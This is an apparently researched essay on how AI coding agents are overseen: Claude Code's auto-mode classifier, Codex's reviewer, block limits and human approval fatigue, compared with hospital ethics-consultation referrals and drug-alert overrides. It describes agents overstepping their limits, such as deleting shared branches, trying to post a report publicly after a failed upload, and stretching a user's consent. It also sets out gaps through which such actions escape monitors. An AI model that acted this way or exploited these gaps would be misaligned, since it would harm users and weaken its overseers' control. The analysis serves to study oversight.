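Users can also tighten the rules in conversation. If a user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow, and the agent cannot lift the restriction by deciding that its purpose has been met. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time to find the restriction, so the restriction is lost if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic recommends a written "deny" rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

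Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier. It also hides the output of the agent's commands, because that output could contain hostile instructions from a file or web page. When Anthropic tested the classifier with the full record, it did worse on overreaching actions, perhaps because the longer record gave the agent's framing more influence. With only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

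If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier cannot determine without the output whether the agent looked up the job ID or invented it. Anthropic has since restored some context, including the state of the repository and the project's written instructions.

### "Clean up old branches", step by step

Suppose the user from the opening example makes the same request in auto mode. The agent first lists the branches on the shared server, which Claude Code allows because listing them changes nothing. The agent then picks out the branches that look old and issues a command to delete them.

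Claude Code checks the user's own rules before it calls the classifier. Git deletes a remote branch with a form of its "push" command, so if the user had earlier allowed every command beginning with "git push", the deletion would run without a classifier check. Anthropic warns that even narrow "allow" rules can permit destructive options. A setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier closes this gap but adds a short delay to each command.

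Suppose the user has no such rule. The fast stage receives the words "clean up old branches" and a command that deletes several shared branches, and it should flag the command. The second stage then checks the block rules, the exceptions and the user's intent. The classifier blocks the command because the agent did not create the branches, no exception applies, and the request names neither the branches nor the server.

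When a command is blocked, the agent is told why and instructed to find a safer way without working around the block. For example, it could delete only local branches, or show the user the list of branches and ask. The user also gets a notification and can approve the blocked command from a menu.

If the user replies "delete the remote branches test-2 and old-login", the classifier should allow the deletion because the reply names the action and its targets. It would do so even if test-2 belonged to a colleague who still needed it, because a soft rule only protects other people's work when the agent is guessing at what the user wants. To protect the colleague's branch from the user's instructions, the organisation would need a hard rule, or it could configure the server to block the deletion.

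### What the second stage gains and loses

In Anthropic's March test, adding the second stage cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the miss rate on real overreaching actions from 6.6% to 17%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, the second stage avoids about 780 false alarms for each extra dangerous action it lets through. Under the cost approach, it is worth having if a miss does less than 780 times the harm of a false alarm. If each false alarm took half a minute of the user's time, 780 would take six and a half hours. Many users would accept one more lost test branch to save that time, but few would accept a lost customer database. The ratio is lower when dangerous actions are more common. If one action in 100 were dangerous instead of one in 1,000, the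 second stage would avoid only about 77 false alarms for each extra miss.

In auto mode, a false alarm usually takes less than half a minute of anyone's time, because the agent tries something else. Even so, using the more cautious fast stage alone would bring back the prompts that auto mode was meant to remove, because auto mode goes back to asking the user after 20 blocks in a session. False alarms would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions with the fast stage alone, compared with about 5,000 with both stages.

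The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in only 52 incidents, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The incidents came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any overreach that nobody noticed.

Anthropic considers 17% a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but possibly worse for anyone who reads every command carefully. In its later study, the classifier stopped far more planted dangerous commands than paid testers did, which suggests that few people read that carefully.

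### Consent stretched to cover a larger act

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were errors about consent, like the mistake over "clean up the PR". In some, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that one approval as covering later actions too. It found evidence of consent but didn't check how much damage the user had consented to.

This mistake is hard to remove because people seldom spell out everything they are permitting. A user who says "get this deployed" has agreed to many small steps without listing them, and a classifier that required a separate yes for each would bring back constant prompting. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt. The current requirement that the user name the dangerous detail is stricter, but the classifier still has to judge whether a message meets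 it.

Products with ordinary prompts can also take consent further than the user intended, because many offer a button that approves future actions along with the current one. In Android Studio, Google's tool for building phone apps, users can choose "Allow" to approve an action once or "Always allow". According to Google's *Manage agent permissions*, a high-level permission, such as writing files, also authorises all the related tools. A user who clicks "Always allow" to save one harmless file may not have meant to approve riskier changes later.

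When a user overrules Codex's reviewer, the approval covers only one retry of the exact action that the reviewer refused, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. The reviewer also checks the retry, and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

### Most blocked actions never reach a person

Blocking an action stops it, whereas escalating it asks a person to decide. Auto mode and Auto-review usually block actions and return the refusal to the agent.

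Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the difference with figures from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain folders and run local commands without approval. It needs permission only to act outside the sandbox, for example to reach the internet.

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| All actions | 10,000 |
| Inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
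| Sent to the reviewer agent | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer agent | 713 |
| Refused | 7 |
| Refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, the user would have faced all 720 requests. With the reviewer agent, a person was asked about only 3 of the 10,000 actions, and the agent itself approved 713. The proportions vary with the task and the sandbox's settings, but a company that reported "720 actions reviewed" would be misleading about how much its staff had seen.

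When a refusal is returned to the agent, false alarms cause little disruption and work can continue while the user is away. Often the agent needs no help because it can take a safe route instead. The classifier also has a narrower task than the agent. As Trębacz and colleagues point out, an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat an approval requirement as one more obstacle.

Some blocked actions need a person to decide what happens next. Anthropic describes a session in which an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. A block alone would have protected the report, but the agent could not have known whether the user wanted to fix the drive, send the report another way or leave it unshared. Repeated blocks can also mean that an agent has misunderstood its task,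 and a person can correct the agent only if they know about the blocks.

Both companies therefore limit how many refusals an agent can collect.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reading and project edits | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
| What the classifier or reviewer sees | User's messages, project instructions, agent's commands | Also the agent's visible messages and command output |
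| When it stops the agent | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| What happens then | Claude Code asks the user about the action | Codex ends the agent's current turn |

Claude Code's limit of 20 refusals applies to the whole session, so even widely spaced false alarms eventually bring in the user. Codex drops old refusals from its count, so only a cluster of them stops the agent. Codex also leaves more actions unreviewed. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong file inside the sandbox triggers no review because it crosses no boundary.

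In March, reaching either limit when no user was present ended the run. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now skips the blocked action and keeps working by default. This helps unattended work, but reaching a limit no longer brings in a person in these sessions, so an overnight agent could have actions blocked repeatedly without anyone finding out until morning.

### Actions that always go to a person

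Users who want to make certain decisions themselves can write an "ask" rule, like the earlier one for "git push". Claude Code will then prompt them even if the classifier would have allowed the command.

Claude Code has a built-in approval prompt that appears in the terminal when the agent tries to delete the user's home folder or another folder that the software treats as critical. If nobody responds within the two-minute countdown, Claude Code refuses the command and the agent continues with other work. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code refuses further deletions of this kind without showing a prompt, until the user sends a new message.

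Here ordinary software judges whether the condition holds, the user decides whether to approve the action, and no response counts as a refusal. That makes the trigger complete, but it covers only two deletion commands and can miss some dangerous uses of them, so Anthropic advises users not to rely on it in place of a sandbox.

Some people go back to manual approval for their riskiest work. Vorwerck quotes Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, who leaves auto mode and checks each of the agent's actions by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, does the same when the agent reviews colleagues' code for him. Anthropic also recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

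This keeps human attention for the few actions that most need it, but the user has to notice that a task has become risky and remember to switch. An "ask" rule removes the need to remember, although the person answering is still the one waiting for the task to continue. Zhou built Nuro's prototype for sending sensitive actions to a human, but he shelved it when Anthropic released auto mode.

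## Referral rules for hospital ethics consultation

Doctors, like users of a coding agent, have to notice that a decision is difficult before they can ask for help with it. Most US hospitals have an ethics consultation service that doctors can consult. *Clinical ethics consultations* (Bell, Salis and colleagues, 2022) defines this as a consultant, team or committee that addresses the ethical issues in a particular patient's case.

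*Clinical ethics case consultation in a university department of cardiology* (Nowak, Schildmann and colleagues, 2021) describes an 84-year-old woman at the university hospital in Halle, Germany, who had needed a ventilator since her resuscitation. Long-term treatment would require an opening in her windpipe and a feeding tube into her stomach. Her two sons and a daughter-in-law gave contradictory accounts of what she would have wanted, and her legal guardian did not know her and felt unable to decide. The ethics team suggested asking the nurse who had cared for her for years at her nursing home.

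At Halle, a consultation starts with a meeting on the ward that lasts 20 to 45 minutes. A consultant goes through the patient's condition and circumstances with the doctors and nurses, and together they identify the ethical question. The consultant also visits the patient and, if possible, the relatives. The ethics team then recommends what to do next and adds a written summary to the patient's record. The median time from request to recommendation is one day.

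### Advice that does not bind

Ethics consultants usually advise and leave the decision to others. At Halle, the treating doctor makes the final decision and is legally responsible for it. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients* that the ethics team at Kaohsiung Medical University Hospital in Taiwan cannot normally override a surrogate, the person who makes decisions for a patient unable to make them. If a surrogate's decision clearly breaks legal or ethical standards, the hospital can bring in its lawyers or its ethics committee.

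Consultants often describe several acceptable options instead of recommending one. *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of hospitals across the country in 2017 and 2018. In the average service, consultants recommended a single best course of action in 46% of cases, described a range of acceptable ones in 50% and made no recommendation in 4%.

Advice can still change a patient's treatment. In another case at Halle, doctors wanted to fit a feeding tube in a patient with advanced dementia who was refusing food. The ethics team consulted a geriatrician, who explained that such refusal was consistent with the disease and that a tube would not help at this stage and might do harm. The doctors dropped the plan. *Clinical Ethics Consultation in Neurology* (Ilse, Alt-Epping and colleagues, 2021) followed up ten recommendations at a German hospital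 and found that doctors had carried out nine.

At every US hospital in the survey with an active service, anyone involved in a case can request a consultation. Only 2.4% of these hospitals require permission from the attending physician, the doctor in charge of the patient, but 55% require that the physician be told first. At more than half of these hospitals, then, a nurse who disagrees with the attending physician can't request a consultation without the physician knowing.

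### Four ways a case reaches an ethicist

| Route | What starts the consultation | Who has to notice the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A doctor, nurse, patient or relative asks for one | The person who asks |
| Compulsory referral | The case involves a decision on the hospital's list | Whoever recognises that the list applies |
| Screening criterion | The patient meets a measurable condition, such as five days in intensive care | Nobody, if staff check the records |
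| Regular prompt | The ethics team asks a department whether it has a difficult case | The staff who answer |

A hospital can combine these routes, and a compulsory list does not stop anyone from requesting a consultation about something else.

### Waiting for a request

The best argument for relying on requests is that people at the bedside notice problems that no list would include. Of the 24 neurological patients whom Ilse and colleagues studied, eight had consultations because doctors or relatives were uncertain but not in open conflict. They were unsure, for example, whether to begin early rehabilitation or whether to implant a pacemaker. A rule that required referral only for disputes would have missed all eight.

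In *The Wide Variability in Ethics Consult Mandates*, the bioethicist James Kirkpatrick says that hospitals generally let doctors decide when to consult other specialists, and he sees little sense in treating ethicists differently. He would rather teach clinicians when an ethicist can help. A doctor who chooses to consult an ethicist is also probably more willing to listen to the advice.

However, few people request ethics consultations. Fox and colleagues found that the median US service handled three cases a year, the same as in 2000, and that 14% of services had handled none in the past year.

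| Hospital beds | Median consultations a year, 2000 | Median consultations a year, 2018 | Services with none in the past year, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 1 | 1 | 27% |
| 100–199 | 3 | 4 | 7% |
| 200–299 | 6 | 6 | 3% |
| 300–399 | 10 | 14 | 0% |
| 400–499 | 12 | 26.5 | 0% |
| 500 or more | 15 | 32 | 0% |

Low consultation numbers do not prove that hospitals are missing cases, because a small hospital may treat few patients whose care raises hard ethical questions. Relias Media's *Too Few Ethics Consults for Children With Chronic Critical Illness* describes better evidence, from a study of 385 such children at six academic centres. All six centres had ethics committees, but fewer than 1% of the children had an ethics consultation, while 12% had a palliative care consultation. The study did not establish how many needed an ethicist, but it is hard to believe that only three or so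 had a question worth discussing, because many of these families face difficult choices about life support.

Clinicians may not know about the ethics service, or may fear judgment or retribution for using it. In interviews for *Clinicians’ Perceptions About Institutional Factors in Moral Distress*, clinicians praised policies that let nurses call the ethics team themselves, because nurses could then avoid a conflict with physicians. Some said ethics consultants had been unhelpful, or had even worsened relations with families. A service with that reputation will get few requests even if clinicians know about it and feel safe calling.

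### Listing the cases that must go to an ethicist

Neal, Pearlman and colleagues surveyed 36 leading hospitals for *Policies for Mandatory Ethics Consultations at U.S. Academic Teaching Hospitals* (2020) and found that half required an ethics consultation in at least one situation. Seventeen of these hospitals named 20 triggers in total.

| Trigger | Times named |
|---|---|
| The family wants treatment that may be inappropriate | 9 |
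| The patient cannot decide and has no representative | 7 |
| Organ donation after the heart has stopped | 1 |
| Starting a machine that does the work of the heart or lungs | 1 |
| Refusing to replace a heart valve in a patient with an infected heart | 1 |
| Collecting sperm after death | 1 |

Compulsory referral is most valuable for patients who have no representative. Under a voluntary system, only the staff treating these patients can request a consultation, and they may see nothing wrong with their own decision.

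The argument is also strong when families and doctors disagree about treatment. David Hwang, a Yale neurologist who worked on the survey, gives the example of a patient with a devastating brain injury whose family wants aggressive treatment that the doctors oppose. One doctor might call the ethics service immediately, while another might refuse the treatment and leave the family to decide whether to go to court. Without a rule, the family's chance of an independent hearing depends on which doctor is on duty.

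Kirkpatrick has doubts about compulsory consultation, but thinks it could get clinicians into the habit of calling an ethicist about other cases too. *Mandatory ethics consultation policy* (Romano, Wahlander and colleagues, 2009) provides some support for this. It studied Columbia University Medical Center, where intensive care patients had 108 compulsory consultations in the year to July 2007 and 60 that the policy did not require. Those 60 alone exceed the median of 41 for all patients at major US teaching hospitals a decade later, although Columbia's doctors may have been unusually keen on ethics consultation anyway.

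Consultations across the whole hospital rose by 84% between 2000 and 2007. The researchers interpret this as a success, but a compulsory policy produces referrals whether or not they help anyone.

Such lists also leave out many of the cases people consider worth raising. *Policy on Inappropriate Treatment Used in 25% of Ethics Consults* (2021) reports that one hospital's ethics committee used its policy on inappropriate treatment in 42 of 178 consultations. If the hospital had accepted only cases covered by that policy, it would have turned away the other 136. A list works only if staff know what is on it, but in the survey by Neal and colleagues, six of the 18 hospitals with compulsory policies had not formally put them in writing.

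### Kaohsiung's rule on withdrawing life support

The hospital in Kaohsiung has one of the broadest compulsory rules. Since 2013 it has required an ethics consultation for every patient whose life support is to be withdrawn. The rule applies as soon as the patient, a relative or a staff member asks to stop treatment. A team of a doctor, a nurse practitioner, a social worker and a psychologist then visits the patient and arranges a meeting between the family and the treating staff.

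Lin and colleagues studied 1,150 adult intensive care patients who had these consultations between 2013 and 2020. Of these, 437 had neurological conditions.

| | 2013–14 | 2018–20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Average days from intensive care admission to consultation** | | |
| Neurological patients | 17.0 | 12.1 |
| Other patients | 16.9 | 14.1 |
| **Share of cases with conflict between family and staff** | | |
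| Neurological patients | 59% | 40% |
| Other patients | 45% | 31% |

For neurological patients, the average time from consultation to withdrawal also fell, from 5.0 days to 2.6. Lin and colleagues credit the compulsory policy and the way the team worked. But the policy covered every patient in the study, so there is no comparison group. The number of consultations also rose every year. If the additional cases were simpler, the share with conflict would have fallen without the team getting any better at resolving it.

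The rule alone also cannot explain why consultations happened sooner, because it takes effect only when someone asks to stop treatment. People must have asked earlier, possibly because the ethics team visited intensive care units to explain the process, and approached patients who had requested hospice advice before anyone formally called for an ethics consultation. A hospital that copied the rule without these visits might not see the same improvement.

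A faster decision is also not always better. After withdrawal, 75% of the neurological patients died in the hospital, compared with 95% of the other patients. Doctors find it particularly hard to predict how neurological patients will do. Lin and colleagues warn that deciding too early puts a patient's survival at risk, while deciding too late can prolong suffering.

### Five days in intensive care

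A screening criterion requires no one to recognise an ethical problem or ask for help. Schildmann, Nadolny and colleagues (2019), in *Do we understand the intervention?*, describe a model developed by the ethicist William Andereck and his colleagues:

1. When a patient has been in intensive care for five days, an ethicist reviews the case.
2. The ethicist contacts the patient, the relatives and the staff to look for disagreements about values, or for circumstances that often lead to them, such as a patient who can't make decisions.
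3. If there is a potential problem, the ethicist tries informal remedies, such as explaining the options, improving communication or raising the question of resuscitation.
4. If these are not enough, the ethicist suggests a formal consultation.

The model's developers based it on their experience that long stays tend to bring ethical difficulties. Many patients will reach five days without any such difficulty, but an unnecessary review takes only some of the ethicist's time and doesn't force the family and staff into a formal meeting. The five-day criterion misses anyone whose crisis comes on the second day, so the hospital still needs to accept requests for consultation.

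Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues (2013), in *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU*, tested the model in a randomised trial in one adult intensive care unit, with 174 patients assigned to the ethicist's review and 210 to the control group. They defined nonbeneficial treatment as life support for patients who had been in the unit for five days and died before leaving the hospital. Researchers can apply this definition only once they know who died, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whom to refer. It also counts treatment as nonbeneficial even if a dying patient wanted the extra time.

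### What palliative care triggers catch and miss

There is more evidence on screening criteria in palliative care, which relieves symptoms and supports seriously ill patients and their families. *Trigger-Based Referral and Needs Assessment in the Intensive Care Unit* (Golestani and Bollig, 2026) reviews this evidence. Typical criteria include advanced cancer, failure of several organs, a long period on a ventilator, repeated admissions to intensive care and a recent cardiac arrest. Hospitals adopted these criteria because individual doctors were referring patients late and inconsistently.

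Depending on the criteria, 14% to 20% of intensive care patients qualify for referral. A unit that admits 1,000 patients a year would refer 140 to 200 of them, whereas ethics services at the largest US hospitals see a median of 32 cases a year. Studies have linked these programmes to more consultations, earlier discussions about the goals of treatment and better records of patients' wishes. The evidence that patients and families feel better off is inconsistent.

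The criteria identify patients who are very ill, but those patients and their families do not necessarily need the most support. In a study at several US centres, researchers compared the usual triggers with relatives' reports of serious unmet needs. The triggers' c-statistic, the probability that they rank a randomly chosen person with such needs above one without them, was close to 0.50, about what chance would give.

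That result casts doubt on using the triggers as a measure of need, but it comes from one study with one questionnaire, which may have missed some needs. The result also may not apply to ethics consultation, because a criterion that fails to predict a family's distress could still predict a dispute over life support.

Some palliative care specialists now favour asking patients and families directly about symptoms, communication and distress. This is difficult in intensive care, where many patients are sedated or cannot speak. In one study, relatives' ratings of symptom intensity agreed acceptably with patients' ratings for only six of ten symptoms, and clinicians' ratings agreed less well. Researchers have also not established what score should lead to a referral, so someone would still have to choose a cut-off if a questionnaire replaced the criteria.

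Golestani and Bollig conclude that meeting a criterion should lead to further assessment, not automatic referral to a specialist. They also suggest testing other ways to start an assessment, such as a clinician's concern or a family's request. They leave open whether criteria, needs assessment or a combination of the two works best, because researchers have not yet compared them properly.

### An email every week

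The cardiology department at Halle tried a simpler approach. Every week, the manager of the ethics committee emailed the same senior cardiologist to ask whether there was a case to discuss. The cardiologist raised the question with the other senior doctors, who passed it on to the ward teams. Staff, patients and relatives could still request a consultation at any time.

A prompt like this makes asking for help routine. A doctor who answers the email doesn't have to decide that a case is serious enough to justify calling in an ethicist. The prompt also costs almost nothing and leaves the choice of cases to people who know the patients.

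Over 19 months, the department had 24 of the hospital's 37 consultations (65%), though it had only 9% of the beds. The weekly email, which no other department received, prompted 18 of the 24. The prompted cases raised much the same issues as the spontaneous ones, so doctors do not seem to have been offering trivial cases just to have something to report.

The email probably does not explain the whole difference. Even without the prompted cases, the department had about five times as many consultations per bed as the rest of the hospital. The email may have reminded people to call at other times, but heart patients may also raise more ethical questions, and the cardiologists had helped set up the service. Figures from before the emails began would help separate these explanations, but Nowak and colleagues give none.

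The email also did little to prompt consultations from people who were not doctors. The department's physicians started 22 of the 24 consultations, and a patient's family doctor and a relative started the other two. No nurse started one, although the department had 75 nurses and 60 physicians. Nowak and colleagues suggest contacting a senior nurse every week as well.

The consultations also often came late. Patients had been in the hospital for a median of 12.5 days before anyone asked for one. Nowak and colleagues suggest raising ethical questions on ordinary ward rounds to identify them sooner.

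### What consultation achieves once there is a conflict

The strongest evidence on consultation itself comes from a randomised trial that Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues published in 2003. It included 551 intensive care patients at seven US hospitals, and every case involved an existing or imminent conflict over values. The researchers offered one group an ethics consultation and gave the other usual care. Relias Media's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* reports the results for patients who died before leaving the hospital.

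| Average days | Consultation offered | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| In hospital | 8.7 | 11.6 |
| In intensive care | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| On a ventilator | 6.5 | 8.2 |

Overall mortality was similar in the two groups, so consultation does not seem to have shortened these stays by causing more deaths. More likely, families and doctors agreed sooner to stop treatment that was not going to save the patient.

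This supports using conflict as a trigger, since the researchers selected their patients that way. But it doesn't show that a hospital should refer everyone who spends five days in intensive care, or every patient whose life support is to be withdrawn, because many of those cases involve no conflict. It also doesn't show how an ordinary hospital would find disputes without researchers looking for them.

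### Formality, delay and deference

Clinicians who must call an ethicist in every listed case may start to treat the consultation as a formality, much as they click past drug warnings on their computers. Kirkpatrick worries that requiring consultations would make them less personal. Tim Lahey, who directs clinical ethics at the University of Vermont Medical Center, does not want clinicians to see his team as outsiders who police them or slow them down.

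Kaohsiung's figures suggest that many compulsory consultations are not urgent. In 2018–20, 60% of those for neurological patients and 69% for other patients involved no conflict between family and staff. Some of these cases involved other disagreements, and families may have valued the meeting even when there was no disagreement. The relatives interviewed were highly satisfied, and all thought hospitals should offer ethics consultation at the end of life. But the researchers used a convenience sample, and relatives who found the meeting pointless may have been less likely to take part.

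Delay is a weaker objection to referral. At Halle, most of the delay came before the request for a consultation. Patients had already spent nearly two weeks in the hospital by then, and the ethics team usually met the staff within 24 hours of the request. A compulsory consultation could still do harm in an emergency, so it is better suited to decisions that can wait a day.

Consultants may also have too much influence. The American Medical Association's *Ethics consultations background reports* (2022) include warnings that consultants may give unsound advice and that others may defer to them too readily. At Kaohsiung, the leader of the ethics team also sometimes served as the second specialist who judged whether a patient's condition was terminal. A family disputing that judgment would then be appealing to one of the people who had made it.

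In the average US ethics consultation service, only 8% of consultants have completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics. This lack of training matters more when referral is compulsory, because doctors who doubt the consultants' competence have to call them anyway.

These objections are weaker when the list of compulsory referrals is short. Vermont requires an ethics consultation when clinicians are considering an abortion at 22 weeks or later, and its ethicists asked clinicians for their views while drafting the policy. Lahey says the aims were to keep compulsory consultations rare, explain the reasons convincingly and make the process efficient. A rule limited to patients without a representative and serious disputes over treatment could meet the same aims. Those are also the cases in which a voluntary system depends most on the doctor whose decision is in question.

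### Where the field agrees and where it does not

Bioethicists in the US have largely settled who may ask for a consultation. In 2000, 24% of hospitals required permission from the patient or surrogate, but by 2018 only 0.2% did. Critical care societies also recommend that a committee review requests for potentially inappropriate treatment and decisions for patients without representatives, so that no doctor has to handle them alone. But Neal and colleagues found in their survey that many leading hospitals have not made this review compulsory.

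Researchers have not settled whether compulsory referral, screening or prompting works best, because most studies cover a single hospital using its own approach. They also disagree about what a consultation should achieve. Relias Media's *Ethicists Have More Evidence That Consults Are Effective but Outcomes Inconsistent* describes a review that linked consultations in adult intensive care to high satisfaction and a better chance of agreement. Other studies measure days of treatment or costs. Bell and colleagues examined 48 studies and found that few used validated measures. They caution that patients and families may not want what clinicians want from a consultation, such as less treatment near death.

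Hospitals collect little of the evidence that could resolve this. The share of US ethics consultation services with a formal process for evaluating their own work fell from 28% in 2000 to 19% in 2018, and none of the services at hospitals with fewer than 100 beds had one. If one of those hospitals introduced a compulsory referral list or a weekly email, it could count the extra consultations but would have little idea whether they had helped.

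## How many referrals reviewers can handle

The median US hospital ethics service handles three cases a year, so its consultants have time to visit each patient. People who use coding agents may face dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day, usually while trying to do something else.

One view is that referring more decisions is always safer, because reviewers can approve a harmless request in seconds but cannot stop a dangerous action they never see. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) gives this view some support, finding that in 14 of 16 tasks participants were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs when they supervised an agent, although supervising took more mental effort. The opposing view is that each needless referral makes reviewers less careful with the next. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft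 argued in a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turned the second view into a simulation. The simulated reviewer judges every case correctly up to a fixed capacity, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately difficult. When the capacity was 25 cases, escalating everything let through 57% of the dangerous actions, while escalating 64% of the actions let through 42%. But Turan assumed that reviewers tire in this way, and only experiments on people can show how much they really tire.

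### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic ran such an experiment before making auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran.

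The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. Fatigue cannot explain most of the failures, because about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

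Anthropic's usage data shows that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents to them. The high approval rate could still reflect careful review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if only one in 1,000 were dangerous. A clearer sign of carelessness is that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that 30.8% of survey respondents reviewed an agent's changes step by step. One interviewee was "in a rush" and so often approved requests without much thought.

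Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval to real sessions in auto mode, all from May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. It rated harm that the user had not explicitly requested at 7 or higher in 6.3% of manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. It covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The users also chose their own settings, and some people switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make that setting look worse than it is.

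The experiment has limits too. The testers were not protecting their own projects, and people may read a command more carefully when it could destroy their own work. Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for this test, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and published the results to justify the new default. The true catch rate for ordinary users could well be higher than 13.6%, but it would have to be more than six times that to match the classifier's.

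### Multiplying the two catch rates

An escalated action is stopped only if the trigger flags it and the reviewer then refuses it. If the reviewer is equally likely to refuse any dangerous action, the share that gets stopped is:

trigger's catch rate × reviewer's catch rate

If a trigger flags 90% of dangerous actions and a reviewer refuses 13.6% of those flagged, together they stop only about 12% of dangerous actions. A perfect trigger would raise this to 13.6%. Keeping the original trigger but finding a reviewer who refuses half of the dangerous actions it flags would raise it to 45%.

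Anthropic's results allow a rough check of this formula. If the classifier had referred the 937 dangerous commands it caught to the testers, they would have refused 137, or 13% of all the dangerous commands. The formula gives 89% times 13.6%, or 12%. Blocking every command the classifier caught would have stopped 89%, so giving these testers the final say would have released 800 dangerous commands.

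People who see only flagged commands might be more suspicious than the testers, who were clicking through routine prompts. But adding human approval to a good classifier doesn't necessarily add protection. That depends on whether the person can overrule the classifier's blocks or can only add new ones. Letting the testers refuse commands that the classifier had allowed would have stopped six more.

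### When people expect trouble

People caught a larger share of bad actions in another experiment, where such actions were far more common than in Anthropic's. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who judged every action individually let through about 40% of the seven, and an automated reviewer let through about 46%. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, but the two experiments used different people, tasks and actions, so the lower rate among Yan's participants may have nothing to do with how common the bad actions were.

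A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the agent still consulted them often, though the average number of prompts fell from 18 to 10.9. They let through about 60% of the overreaching actions, and had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead.

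The people who received fewer prompts were less careful with them, which counts against the simplest version of the fatigue argument. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, so the study provides little evidence about someone who has already answered 200.

Reviewers can also work hard and still check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers check code that an agent had written. Some of the code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect, and the programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they got wrong, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

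The programmers did some extra checking in all but six cases, but much of it could not have revealed the problem. In one task, the agent's code for a running bill ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not have exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

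A visible failure seemed to make programmers more alert, but not for long. When a hidden defect came right after a task with failed tests, they fixed it 12 times out of 24. When one correct piece of work came in between, they fixed it once out of 11 times. That second group had only six people, so the effect may be much smaller than it looks.

### Doctors and drug alerts

Doctors have long faced a similar problem, because prescribing software warns them about allergies, doses and dangerous drug combinations. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that doctors overrode 46% to 96% of these alerts.

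Depending on the study, reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of those overrides appropriate. Doctors may also override an alert and still act on it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* notes that a doctor might continue the prescription but later stop one of the drugs, or order a heart tracing. A high override rate can therefore mean that the alerts are poor, the doctors are careless, or the software does not record what the doctors did next.

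In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used records from 112 primary care clinicians to try to separate possible causes of alert fatigue. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. But clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

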